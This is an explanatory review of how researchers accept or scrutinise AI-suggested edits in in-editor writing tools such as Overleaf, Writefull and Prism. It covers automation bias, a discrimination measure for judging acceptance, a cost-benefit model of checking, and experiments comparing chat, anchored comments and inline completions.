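# Do authors examine AI-suggested edits? In-editor revision and uncritical acceptance in research writing

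## How AI edits reach a manuscript, and what uncritical acceptance means

Many researchers now ask a language model to improve the wording of their papers. Overleaf (2026), which runs an online editor for scientific papers, reports from its own product survey that 81.6% of users use AI in their research or studies. The model proposes changes, and the author accepts, rejects or refines each one. In chat revision, the older method, the author copies a passage into a separate conversation window and copies the answer back. With in-editor revision, the suggestions appear in the author's own document, where the author can apply them with a click. This saves copying and pasting and leaves fewer steps between a model's proposal and the text that goes to a journal. It is an open question whether authors then examine the suggestions more closely or accept them without checking.

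Several of the tools run in Overleaf, where authors write in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents. Digital Science (2025), the company behind Overleaf, launched the AI Assist package in June 2025, with language tools from Writefull, another of its products. In December, Digital Science (2025) invited users to test a newer assistant. Since July 2026, every Overleaf plan has included some AI tools, but the chat-based AI Assistant comes only with paid plans and with Commons AI, a licence for whole universities.

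The general AI laboratories have also tried this. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* describes a LaTeX workspace where the model edits the document directly when the author asks. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reports in *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026) that OpenAI will close Prism on January 1, 2027 and then delete its data, and that it offers users a guide for moving to Codex, its coding product. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*, citing The Information, reports that the Prism team is also moving to Codex.

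### One sentence, five ways of working

An observational study, in which doctors chose the doses and the researchers only watched, might report that "Patients who took the higher dose tended to have fewer relapses over the period of time in which we followed them." A model asked to tighten this sentence might return "The higher dose reduced relapses during follow-up." The new ending is an improvement, but the new beginning turns a correlation into a cause. The study cannot support that claim, since the doctors may have given the higher dose to healthier patients. A suggestion is sound if it would improve the text and flawed if it would introduce an error or an unsuitable change, and this rewrite contains a change of each kind.

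In **chat revision**, the author sees a finished sentence, usually with no marks on it. To find out what changed, she must compare it with her original, and she may not do so because "reduced" reads so smoothly. She has to paste the answer into the manuscript over her own sentence, so the document's history records an ordinary edit by her. In *PaperDebugger*, Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026), who built an in-editor tool, make this a main complaint against outside tools. They write that the feedback, the changes and the reasoning disappear once the window closes. That is too strong for chat services that save conversations, but even a saved conversation has no link to the sentence it altered.

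Moving the chat into the editor does not by itself remove the problem. *OverleafCopilot* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Overleaf extension that polished a passage with one click and could copy the result to the clipboard. Overleaf's current assistant is a chat panel beside the text. The author highlights a sentence and types a request, and the assistant focuses on the highlighted words. According to Overleaf's documentation page *AI assistant*, the company does not store the conversation between sessions, so the reasoning behind a change can be lost here too. The same page describes automatic insertion of citations. The author picks a suggested paper, and the assistant adds it to the text and the bibliography.

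**Inline completion.** Suppose the author has typed only "Patients who took the higher dose". The editor proposes a continuation at the cursor, typically in grey, such as "relapsed less often, which confirms the drug's effect." One keystroke usually accepts it, and typing on dismisses it. Overleaf's *AI features* lists sentence completion as an optional setting. The author has no earlier wording to compare the proposal with, so she can only ask whether it is what she was going to write, which is harder to judge with the words already in front of her. She can undo the insertion, but if she leaves it, it looks exactly like the text she typed.

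**An anchored comment** is a remark the model attaches to the sentence, for example "Wordy. Could you state the finding more directly?" Revise's *Reviewing AI Changes*, the help page of a general-purpose AI editor, describes such a comment as a note that "changes nothing until you act on it". Clicking the remark only opens or closes it, so the author has to write the new wording. She may well keep "tended to" and shorten the rest, but she may also write "reduced" herself, since the remark encourages directness. A comment therefore guards against wording she has not read but does little against errors she makes in answering it.

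The record of comments on a manuscript depends on the editor. Overleaf's *Track changes* explains that users can reply to a co-author's comment, resolve it (which archives it) or delete it permanently. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* warns that exported backups omit comments, so anyone who exports a project before Prism closes will not have its comments in the backup.

**A patch shown as a diff.** A diff marks the text a suggestion would delete and insert, and a patch packages the suggestion so that one click applies it. PaperDebugger, a browser extension for Overleaf, uses both. The author selects a sentence, adds it to a panel, requests a critique or a rewrite, inspects the text before and after, and clicks to apply the patch to the LaTeX source. A rewrite might include the useful phrase "during follow-up" but also replace "tended to have fewer" with "reduced", which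 makes the claim causal. The diff shows the change to "reduced", but an author who applies the patch to get "during follow-up" also gets the causal claim, unless the tool lets her accept the changes separately.

Hou and colleagues keep a lasting history of these exchanges that the author can go back to. Prism offers "Keep" and "Undo" for model-generated LaTeX and applies suggested fixes directly. Its version history may let the author restore earlier text.

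Nor does every in-editor tool insist on the diff. In its user guide, Writefull describes a button that hides the marks to make suggestions easier to read. An author who switches them off sees what a chat user sees, a clean new sentence, except that it is now one click from the manuscript. The guide also describes a percentage beside each suggestion, the model's own confidence that the edit is correct, and tells users that 86% is high enough to accept with confidence. That figure comes from the system that made the suggestion. It is no second opinion, and nothing in the wording of the example sentence reveals how the doctors assigned the doses. (Overleaf has since removed the separate Writefull toolbar and moved its tools into the editor's own menus.)

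**Batch acceptance.** Finally, the sentence may be one of forty that the model has changed, and the author may accept all the changes with one decision. How much one decision covers varies widely by tool. Writefull's "Accept all" button covers the edits in one sentence. Hilde explains in *Writefull's language check in Overleaf just got ten times better* that the author can accept all the edits on a sentence's card at once or review them one by one, and that clicking on an edit shows its confidence figure. An author who accepts the whole card at once can do so without seeing those figures.

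The June 2026 version of Revise's *Reviewing AI Changes* describes an "Accept All" control for the model's edits, which previews the result when the author hovers over it, and a review mode that steps through the edits one at a time. Overleaf's documentation of its AI tools and OpenAI's help page for Prism don't describe an accept-all control for the whole document. That omission is weak evidence about the products themselves, which change often.

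Overleaf does let users accept all tracked changes at once, meaning the marked edits that co-authors leave in a shared document. A user selects the entire text, chooses "Accept selected changes" and confirms in a pop-up window. An author could accept a model's suggestions the same way if they had been entered as tracked changes. Copying a project has the same effect without the author deciding on any of the edits because, as Overleaf warns, the copy contains every tracked change already applied, without the marks. An older version may still let the author reconstruct what changed, but it doesn't show whether she looked at the sentence about relapses before she clicked.

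### Accepting, rejecting and refining

An author accepts a suggestion by applying it unchanged, rejects it by keeping the existing wording, and refines it by asking for a revised version or editing it by hand. If she takes "during follow-up" but restores "tended to have fewer relapses", she has refined the rewrite, which is the best of the three responses in this case.

Tools support these choices unevenly. With Writefull's paraphrasing tool, an author can generate another version and switch between versions before replacing her text. Its "Block Edit" button permanently rejects a suggestion so that it does not return. However, authors do much of their refining without using the buttons. An author may apply a patch and then fix it by typing, and a program that counts only clicks will record an acceptance. Or she may copy a suggestion and paste only half of it. Hou and colleagues count views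 of diffs, copied suggestions and inserted patches separately, which is better than a single total, but those counts do not capture what the author did to the words afterwards.

A suggestion that an author never clicks is also ambiguous, because she may have considered and disliked it or never noticed it. Anyone calculating an acceptance rate has to decide whether to include such suggestions in the denominator, and the choice can change the rate substantially.

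### Uncritical acceptance and discrimination

Uncritical acceptance means accepting a suggestion without judging whether it is sound. It can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough independent checking. The definition depends on what the author does, not on the quality of the resulting text. An author who applies forty patches unread has accepted them uncritically even if all forty are sound. An author who thinks hard about "reduced" but accepts it because she misremembers her study's design has made a mistake, but she has not accepted the edit uncritically.

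A high acceptance rate therefore proves very little about whether an author examines suggestions. If a model's suggestions are mostly sound, a careful author will accept most of them. She would show judgment by accepting sound suggestions more often than flawed ones. Her discrimination is the share of sound suggestions she accepts minus the share of flawed suggestions she accepts.

Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, 80 sound and 20 flawed, and two authors each accept 70 of them.

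| | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Acceptance rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 70% | 75 points |
| Author B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 0 points |

A usage log that records only acceptances would look the same for both authors. But B accepted seven times as many flawed changes as A and rejected twice as many sound ones (24 against 12). B's choices were no better than accepting changes at random 70% of the time.

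An author's acceptance rate is only loosely related to how well they discriminate between sound and flawed suggestions. Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are sound, *s* the share of sound suggestions the author accepts, and *f* the share of flawed suggestions they accept. The acceptance rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and discrimination is *s* − *f*. Suppose an author receives 100 suggestions, 80 of them sound, and accepts 70. At best, the author accepts 70 sound suggestions and no flawed ones, for a discrimination of 87.5 points. At worst, the author accepts all 20 flawed suggestions and only 50 sound ones, for −37.5 points. A perfect judge would accept 80%, more than either A or B.

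Zero discrimination does not prove uncritical acceptance either. B may have accepted the edits without reading them, or may have read them all but lacked the knowledge to tell good from bad. The second explanation is quite plausible for an author who is working in a second language and does not notice when a phrase is slightly off. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence about the process, such as reading time or what authors say while they work. The remedies also differ, since an author who does not read the edits may need a reason to pause and read them, while one who reads them but cannot judge them may need an explanation of the change.

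Outside an experiment, discrimination is hard to observe because someone must know which suggestions were flawed. In the relapse example, "reduced" might have been a sound suggestion if the researchers had assigned the doses at random. The author is best placed to know this, but her click can't establish whether the suggestion was sound, because her judgment is what is being tested. Software that records the click has less information than she does. An experimenter can plant suggestions known to be flawed, or have experts grade the suggestions afterwards without seeing what the authors chose. Even then, the samples are small. If the decisions are independent, the estimate of zero for B has a 95% margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, mostly because it rests on only 20 flawed suggestions.

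Authors can also err the other way, by rejecting sound suggestions out of distrust. An author who rejects everything keeps out every improvement as well as every flawed change, and her discrimination is zero, the same as that of an author who accepts everything. The two shares therefore need to be reported together, because the difference between them doesn't show whether an author is too trusting or too suspicious. This matters when judging an interface. If a redesign made B warier, B might accept only 28 sound suggestions and 7 flawed ones. The acceptance rate would halve to 35%, and half as many errors would get through, which could easily be mistaken for closer scrutiny. But B would miss 52 improvements instead of 24, and still couldn't tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

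## Why in-editor revision might raise or lower scrutiny

Seeing changes marked in a diff, with the surrounding text in view, should help an author tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, but one-click application may tempt her to accept them without checking. Both arguments can be tested by experiment, and each rests on a premise that may be false.

### The case for closer scrutiny

A diff takes the author straight to the word "reduced", whereas after a chat revision she has to search for the changes. The nearest experimental analogue is in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), where people tried to find a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Others got the same route as written directions ("left, left, up") and had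 to trace it themselves. On medium and hard mazes, people with the highlighted route followed wrong answers less often, and the written directions helped no more than the answer alone. In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the route blue from the point where it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

A diff is like the highlighted route, and a clean rewritten paragraph is like the list of directions. But a route through a wall is visibly wrong, whereas a diff shows only where the text changed, and the author must still work out whether the change is an error. If the argument holds, discrimination should be higher with a diff than with clean text, mostly for flaws she can recognise from the words, such as a dropped "not" or an altered number. The argument's weakest premise is that she reads the marks at all. They make a heavily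 edited paragraph tiring to read, and she may hide them if the tool lets her.

Having the manuscript in view should also help authors catch suggestions that read well but conflict with something elsewhere in the paper. They can quickly scroll to the methods section, which records that doctors chose the doses. But chat users usually have the paper open in another window, so in-editor revision may save little effort, and an author focused on a highlighted sentence may not scroll at all.

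*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a more formal argument for judging small edits one at a time. It models a person with limited effort who must decide whether to accept a language model's claim, and who can check the whole claim once or check its details separately. With the same total effort, a series of local checks can rarely accept false claims and usually accept true ones in cases where a single check of the whole fails at one of these. The proof requires each local check to be easy enough to make up for the smaller share of effort it receives and the added chances of error from making several checks.

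Many wording edits meet that condition, because an author can judge a phrase like "during follow-up" in seconds. A shift in the paper's argument may not meet it, because a model can spread the shift over a dozen edits that each look harmless. The prediction is that authors who decide edit by edit will reject more flawed changes than authors who decide on whole paragraphs, without also rejecting more of the sound ones.

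Refinement lets an author keep the good part of a suggestion and change the rest. In the user study for *OmniScribble* (2026), a tool for making animated sketches, participants accepted most of the AI's proposals immediately, but five of the eight intervened at least once. They fixed small spatial errors by hand because asking for a new version might have discarded parts they liked. A writer could likewise keep one of the edits "during follow-up" and "reduced" and change the other. If in-editor revision encourages this, experimenters should see more partial acceptances. Undo is a weaker safeguard because it helps only authors who notice the flaw, and having it available may lead authors to accept suggestions before checking them.

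### The case for less scrutiny

Accepting a suggested edit takes less effort than evaluating it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how AI assistants usually present a long list of revisions and then ask whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some of the revisions requires the author to evaluate and act on each one. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes a measure of this imbalance called the "amplification ratio", which is the entropy (information, in bits) of the system's output divided by the entropy of the user's input. A choice between accepting and rejecting carries at most one bit. If an author accepts 90% of the time, each decision carries about half a bit, and if she always accepts, her decisions carry no information.

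If people accept suggestions to avoid effort, more flawed ones should get through when acting on a doubt takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers who checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers were told that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted them, including the errors. Half the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others).

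That result also shows the main weakness in the argument about effort. Authors most want to avoid reading and thinking, and thinking about a suggestion takes just as long whichever button they click afterward. Adding work before acceptance is a different manipulation, and Tao and colleagues found that students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted fewer flawed suggestions.

People tend to assume that text is right when it reads smoothly. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a qualitative study of people writing with AI, participants often accepted suggestions because the prose was credible and well formed, and praised the sentences regardless of their content. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also says that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible. According to the medical review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, people accept a coherent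 recommendation more readily because it reduces the effort of coming up with an alternative.

An experimenter could test whether polish lowers scrutiny by giving authors the same flawed claim in polished and in clumsy wording. Even if authors accepted the polished version far more often, the result would be weak evidence that in-editor revision lowers scrutiny, because a chat window returns the same polished sentence. The marks in a diff might even raise scrutiny by making the sentence read less smoothly.

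**Defaults.** A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. One participant in *Reactive Writers* said that suggestions were "more like a default", and some others did not see themselves as making a choice, because the text appeared in the editor automatically. Whether this carries over to revision depends on the tool. The author's sentence is the default if a patch waits for a click, but the model's sentence is the default when Prism applies a fix directly. If this argument is right, authors will end up with more flawed text when fixes are applied directly, even if the suggestions are identical.

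Researchers may be especially relaxed about wording. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 writers. Those who care mainly about content, including academics, wanted ownership of the planning, while those who care mainly about form wanted control over the phrasing and reviewing. With so few interviews this is only a hint, but a scientist who considers phrasing secondary to content has less reason to resist a suggested phrase.

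Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation and medicine long before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues. It covers commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct alerts from prescribing software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software did not flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. An editor that marks only some sentences could have the same effect, because authors may assume the unmarked ones have been checked. Data on accepted suggestions cannot show this, since an unmarked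 sentence has no suggestion to accept.

A long run of good suggestions may also make writers less attentive, an effect researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. For editing, this implies that a writer would be more likely to accept the same flawed suggestion after forty good ones than after four.

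The most doubtful premise is that authors behave like operators watching a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. An author revising her own paper is closer to those experts, although she may not feel like one after checking dozens of punctuation changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

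### What a check is worth

None of this establishes how much checking an author should do. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues, in the context of factory inspection, that we can't tell whether people rely too much on a system until we define the optimal amount of checking. A simple model provides that benchmark.

Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is flawed, *d* the chance that a check finds the flaw if there is one, *L* the cost of letting the flaw through, and *c* the cost of the check. (In the previous section *p* stood for the share of sound suggestions; here it is the flawed share.) A check saves *L* only when the suggestion is flawed and the author notices, so on average it saves *p·d·L*. Checking pays when

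*p·d·L* > *c*.

Suppose that 5% of suggestions are flawed, that a check finds 80% of the flaws, and that a missed flaw costs an hour of somebody's time. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. Reading a diff for one minute pays, and looking up a source for five minutes does not. If only 1% of suggestions are flawed, a check is worth about half a minute and neither pays. The answer is just as sensitive to what a flaw costs:

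| Cost of a missed flaw | Worth of a check at *p* = 5% | Worth of a check at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (an awkward phrase) | 0.4 minutes | 0.08 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 0.48 minutes |
| 10 hours (a false claim that needs a published correction) | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

The figures are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic enough. An author who gives every suggestion the same attention is probably checking commas too closely and causal claims not closely enough.

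The same arithmetic applies to the decision to ask for a suggestion. At *p* = 5% and *L* = 60, accepting a suggestion unread loses her three minutes on average. Reading it for one minute cuts the total to 1.6 minutes, one for the reading and 0.6 for the flaws she still misses. A suggestion that saves her two minutes of writing is therefore worth having only if she reads it. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of long-term users of language models, reaches a similar conclusion, that the tool saves time only if prompting, verifying and repairing take less time than the old way of working. Some participants had stopped using the tool for tasks it could do in principle, because checking was too much trouble.

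*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another: a stronger check is worthwhile only if the extra errors it catches justify the extra effort. The same comparison applies to an author who has already read the diff. If her reading catches 80% of the flaws, only about 1% of all suggestions are still flawed and unnoticed, so even a perfect follow-up check would save her an average of just 0.6 minutes per suggestion. The five-minute look-up would be worthwhile only if a missed flaw lost her more than eight hours.

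This second calculation assumes that the remaining flaws are as serious as the ones she caught. They may be worse, because a reader of the diff catches clumsy phrases but misses a reference that does not support the claim.

### Consequences for in-editor revision

The inequality does not include the effort of applying a suggestion. An author who wants to use a suggestion has to apply it whether or not she has checked it, so making this easier does not change the value of checking. If one-click application lowers scrutiny, it must do so through some other mechanism.

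In-editor revision could lower scrutiny if an author gets into the habit of accepting edits without thinking. It could also leave more flaws in her paper by increasing the number of suggestions she applies. An author who would have pasted 40 suggestions from a chat window may apply 200 in an editor. If 5% of suggestions are flawed (*p* = 5%) and she still catches 80% of the flaws, the average number left in her paper rises from 0.4 to 2, even though she checks each suggestion just as well. Checking all 200 would also take 200 minutes, which is a lot to ask before a deadline, when she has less time to spare.

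The remaining possibility is that the convenience of in-editor revision removes reading that authors used to do by accident. To paste a chat answer back, the author has to find the place and fit the new sentence between its neighbours, and she may notice a problem as she does so. If five in every hundred suggestions are flawed and she catches three in ten of those flaws this way, an average of 3.5 flawed suggestions would reach the paper by chat, compared with all five by patch unless she reads the diff. It is unknown whether authors catch that many while copying and pasting, and they can also paste without reading.

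A diff lowers *c* only for some flaws. It makes changes in wording quick to find, but it doesn't shorten the search for a fact outside the document, such as whether a suggested reference reports the result the sentence attributes to it. The chance of catching a flaw also varies by type. Workers in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of the errors in which digits had changed, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules, although the rules were on the screen. If *d* is 0.31 and the other values stay the same, a check is worth 56 seconds, slightly less than the minute the reading takes. To catch such flaws, an author needs knowledge of the subject more than clearer marking of the edits.

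Checks can also do harm by leading nervous authors to reject sound suggestions. One figure in that experiment was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of the workers judged it correctly. A fuller model would subtract the value of the rejected suggestions.

An author who checks every suggestion can end up with as many flaws in her paper as one who checks none, if the second author uses a better model. If 5% of suggestions are flawed (*p* = 5%) and she checks them all, catching 80% of the flaws, one flaw per 100 suggestions remains, the same as if *p* is 1% and she checks nothing. A better model can therefore make up for less checking, but an author who checks less as models improve may end up with no fewer flaws than before. Accepting every suggestion uncritically in the second case is not a mistake if a flaw takes an hour to deal with. Someone has to measure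 *p* to know which case applies.

An author decides whether to check an edit based on her own time, but many of her mistakes waste other people's time too. Suppose a missed flaw wastes an hour in total, with 15 minutes lost by the author and 45 by readers who build on the wrong claim. If a one-minute check has a 4% chance of catching such a flaw, it saves her 0.6 minutes on average, so she skips it, even though it would save everyone together 2.4 minutes. Reviewers and journals can shift some of the burden back to her, but only for the flaws they find.

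### Do people check the way the model says they should?

The best evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit comes from maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. As they predicted, participants relied less on the AI's wrong answers when checking took less effort, and also when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

But rewards did not improve accuracy in the emissions task, where Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The two bonuses were quite different, since the maze players earned theirs with every correct answer, while the emissions workers competed for a prize that most of them would not get. The researchers also suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best on a hard task.

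In the interviews and written answers collected for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they checked a model's output according to how serious the consequences of an error might be, and 11% said they did not check at all. These reports concern general use of language models, and people may describe themselves as more systematic than they are.

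A more basic objection is that authors do not know *p*. People learn from errors, but perhaps not much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen a diagram-drawing tool make one error bid an average of $0.27 to use it, and people who had seen five errors bid $0.21. A bid also reflects the tool's benefits, so it need not fall fivefold, but the response looks mild. In the emissions experiment, it made no difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Workers' general attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, did predict how many errors they missed, so an author's beliefs about *p* may come largely from opinions she already held.

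She also can't easily find out what *p* is. An author who accepts suggestions unread never sees the flaws, so in her experience the model makes none. Even if she checks carefully, she learns slowly. With *d* = 0.8 and *L* = 60, a one-minute reading is no longer worth the time once *p* drops below about 2%. To be 95% confident that *p* was that low, she would have to find no flaws in roughly 140 suggestions, with checks that catch every flaw.

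Taken literally, a confidence figure of 86% from Writefull means *p* = 14%. A check is then worth 6.7 minutes if a flaw would waste an hour, and about half a minute if it would waste five minutes. Writefull's advice to accept edits at 86% may therefore be reasonable for grammar but would be poor for a claim about what a drug does.

The other objection is that people do not allocate attention by calculating costs and benefits. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with such calculation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model, in the tradition of simple neural networks, that reproduces the main findings on complacency, including that handing control back to the operator from time to time helps prevent it. If such a model is right, attention can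 fade without anyone having judged that checking is no longer worthwhile.

In writing, handing control back would mean making the author write some of the edits herself. One of Arnold and Kim's prototypes does roughly this. It highlights words she might change and hints at an alternative, but leaves her to make the edit. They have tried it only informally.

An experiment could test whether authors accept edits out of habit or because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. Researchers would show authors a long series of suggestions, 1% of them flawed, then raise the share to 5% and tell them so. Authors who weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a flaw should immediately slow down and start reading the diffs, while those who click from habit would keep accepting edits at about the same speed and let most of the new flaws into their papers.

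## Experiments that compare chat, anchored comments and inline suggestions

Students who got AI feedback as comments in a document changed less of its wording than students who got it in a chat window, and they felt more like its authors. But people who got inline completions, AI sentences that also appear in the document, at the cursor, often treated them as the default. Like a comment, a patch applies to a sentence the author has already written, but it also supplies wording that she can accept with one action, as an inline completion does.

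### Anchored comments against chat

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of feedback directly. The participants were 22 university students aged 18 to 24, nearly all fluent in English. In a session of about an hour, each student revised four essays in Microsoft Word, two with each interface. The essays were published samples for American college writing tests, all of average standard, with noticeable problems in grammar, word choice and style. With each interface, students had eight minutes to improve one essay's language (the local task) and eight minutes to improve another's argument and organisation (the global task). The researchers randomly chose which interface came first and varied which essays were used with each.

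In both conditions, a custom Word add-in delivered feedback from a language model. In the chat condition, the student typed a request and received a long reply that she could copy from. In the anchored condition, she typed the same kind of request, such as asking for every verb tense disagreement, and received separate comments attached to particular words. To place a comment, the model must quote the words the comment refers to. If those words occur more than once, the software widens the quotation to the sentence, then if necessary to the paragraph, until it matches only one place. It discards any comment whose quotation is not in the essay. The full system also lets writers reply to comments and start their own, but the researchers switched these features off so the anchored condition could not turn into a chat.

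The add-in recorded what the students copied and from where, and saved the document every ten seconds. After using each interface, the students filled in one questionnaire on control and authorship and another on workload.

| Average | Chat | Anchored comments | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, local task | 199 | 35 | 1.55 |
| Words per paste, global task | 186 | 69 | 0.98 |
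| Share of essay changed, local task | 22.5% | 6.8% | 0.87 |
| Mental demand | 51.8 | 80.7 | 1.01 |
| Effort | 41.4 | 73.0 | 1.11 |
| Physical demand | 25.5 | 50.7 | 0.80 |

Here *d* is the average difference between a student's two results divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. Students pasted much smaller pieces of text with comments, but the number of pastes did not differ significantly between the interfaces. In the global task, the share of the essay that changed did not differ significantly either (*d* = 0.21), perhaps because reorganising an argument means moving a lot of text whatever form the advice takes.

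Students also felt more ownership with comments. They agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision (an average of 4.0, against 2.3 with chat) and that they were in control (4.1, against 3.5). Agreement was also significantly higher with comments on two other statements, about the size of their contribution and about putting their name to the review. The difference on a fifth statement, about being responsible for at least part of the text, was not significant. In the interviews, one student said that with chat they "kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay" after reading it over. Another said that the comments made them ask, "Do I actually want this change in there?"

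### Do smaller edits show better judgement?

Lou and colleagues argue that each comment gives writers a natural point to pause and evaluate, which interrupts uncritical copying. The interviews support this, but the behavioural measures are harder to interpret.

The average chat reply was 302 words long and the average comment was 29. Students who pasted whole replies would therefore produce pastes about ten times as long as students who pasted whole comments, though both would be equally uncritical. In the local task, the average paste was about two-thirds as long as a reply in the chat condition and slightly longer than a comment in the anchored condition. Some of those pastes may have been essay text that students were moving, but the lengths provide no evidence that students were more selective with comments than with replies.

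The share of the essay that changed is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how the software divides up its advice, but it doesn't separate needed changes from unneeded ones. The researchers describe a "splatter" effect, in which chat revisions spread into sentences that did not need changing. A lower share could therefore reflect good judgement, but it could also mean that writers left errors in place, and the essays contained many. The paper concludes that the revisions were of comparable quality with both interfaces, but its results include no quality ratings.

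Suppose a model proposes 40 changes to an essay, 32 of them sound and 8 flawed. A student who pastes in the whole rewrite accepts them all, so her discrimination is zero. A student who makes only 12 of the changes might choose 12 sound ones, for a discrimination of 37.5 points. Or she might work through the first 12 comments and run out of time, in which case her discrimination is also zero if those comments are typical of the rest. The essay changes by roughly the same amount whichever way she arrives at her 12 changes. Comments make it easier to decide on each change separately than pasting in a rewrite does, but the experiment did not measure how well students decided.

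The extra effort is also hard to interpret. Lou and colleagues call it a "desirable difficulty", a term from the psychology of learning for obstacles that lead to deeper processing. Some of it was probably typing, since physical demand doubled. The students spent almost the same time on the local task with both interfaces (456 seconds with comments and 453 with chat) and only half a minute longer on the global task with comments, but the eight-minute limit left little room for a bigger difference.

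Chat replies also often contained finished text, while comments mostly contained advice. One student said of the comments that the system "suggests what to do—it doesn't tell you what to write". The experiment therefore compares different kinds of help as well as different places to show it. If students could apply a finished rewrite of each sentence with a click, they would still decide on one change at a time, but they would no longer have to compose anything. The study didn't test such patches, so its results don't transfer directly to them.

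### Sentences that arrive mid-thought

*Reactive Writers* studied inline completion by asking 19 people in the United States and Britain to write a short statement on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggested text at the cursor whenever they stopped typing for about two seconds. The researchers had set it to favour one side. Straight after writing, each participant watched a replay of the session, and the interviewer paused it at key moments to ask what they had been thinking. The researchers revealed the assistant's bias only after the interview.

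Many participants described losing their own train of thought. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which took less effort than working out what they wanted to say. If they accepted it, they often changed a word or added their own experience but kept the idea. One participant, unsure whether the good outweighed the bad, carefully refined the model's claim that "overall, social media is good for society" by deleting "overall", but kept the rest of the claim.

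Two participants said they read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then began "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". This uncritical acceptance developed after a run of suggestions they liked, as research on complacency would predict. Not everyone came to trust the assistant. Three participants found it intrusive throughout, and one of them typed fast to stop it from interrupting.

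The researchers reanalysed the logs of a larger, earlier experiment to look for the same pattern. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had asked 1,506 people to write on the same question. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, some with one that criticised it and some alone. After incomplete and unusual records were removed, 1,291 sessions remained.

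People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone (roughly 249 seconds versus 269). Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Based on the pauses of people who wrote alone, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been on those people's screens for only 72 seconds, and they attribute most of the difference to reading and evaluating. So on the whole, writers paid attention to the suggestions, but they mainly checked whether they agreed with them.

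An author's agreement with a suggested edit is a poor test of it in a research paper, though it may be all there is to check in an opinion piece. An author who has spent three years studying a drug may well believe that her results confirm its effect. If the AI completes "Patients who took the higher dose" with that claim, her opinion gives her no reason to reject it. She has to think about how the doctors chose the doses to see the problem.

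The suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. The researchers sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and access to news, and compared how often each assistant suggested a topic with how often it appeared in the finished posts. Topic frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in topic frequency in the posts, and for 51% when counting only the words people had typed themselves. Someone who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing something about it in their own words.

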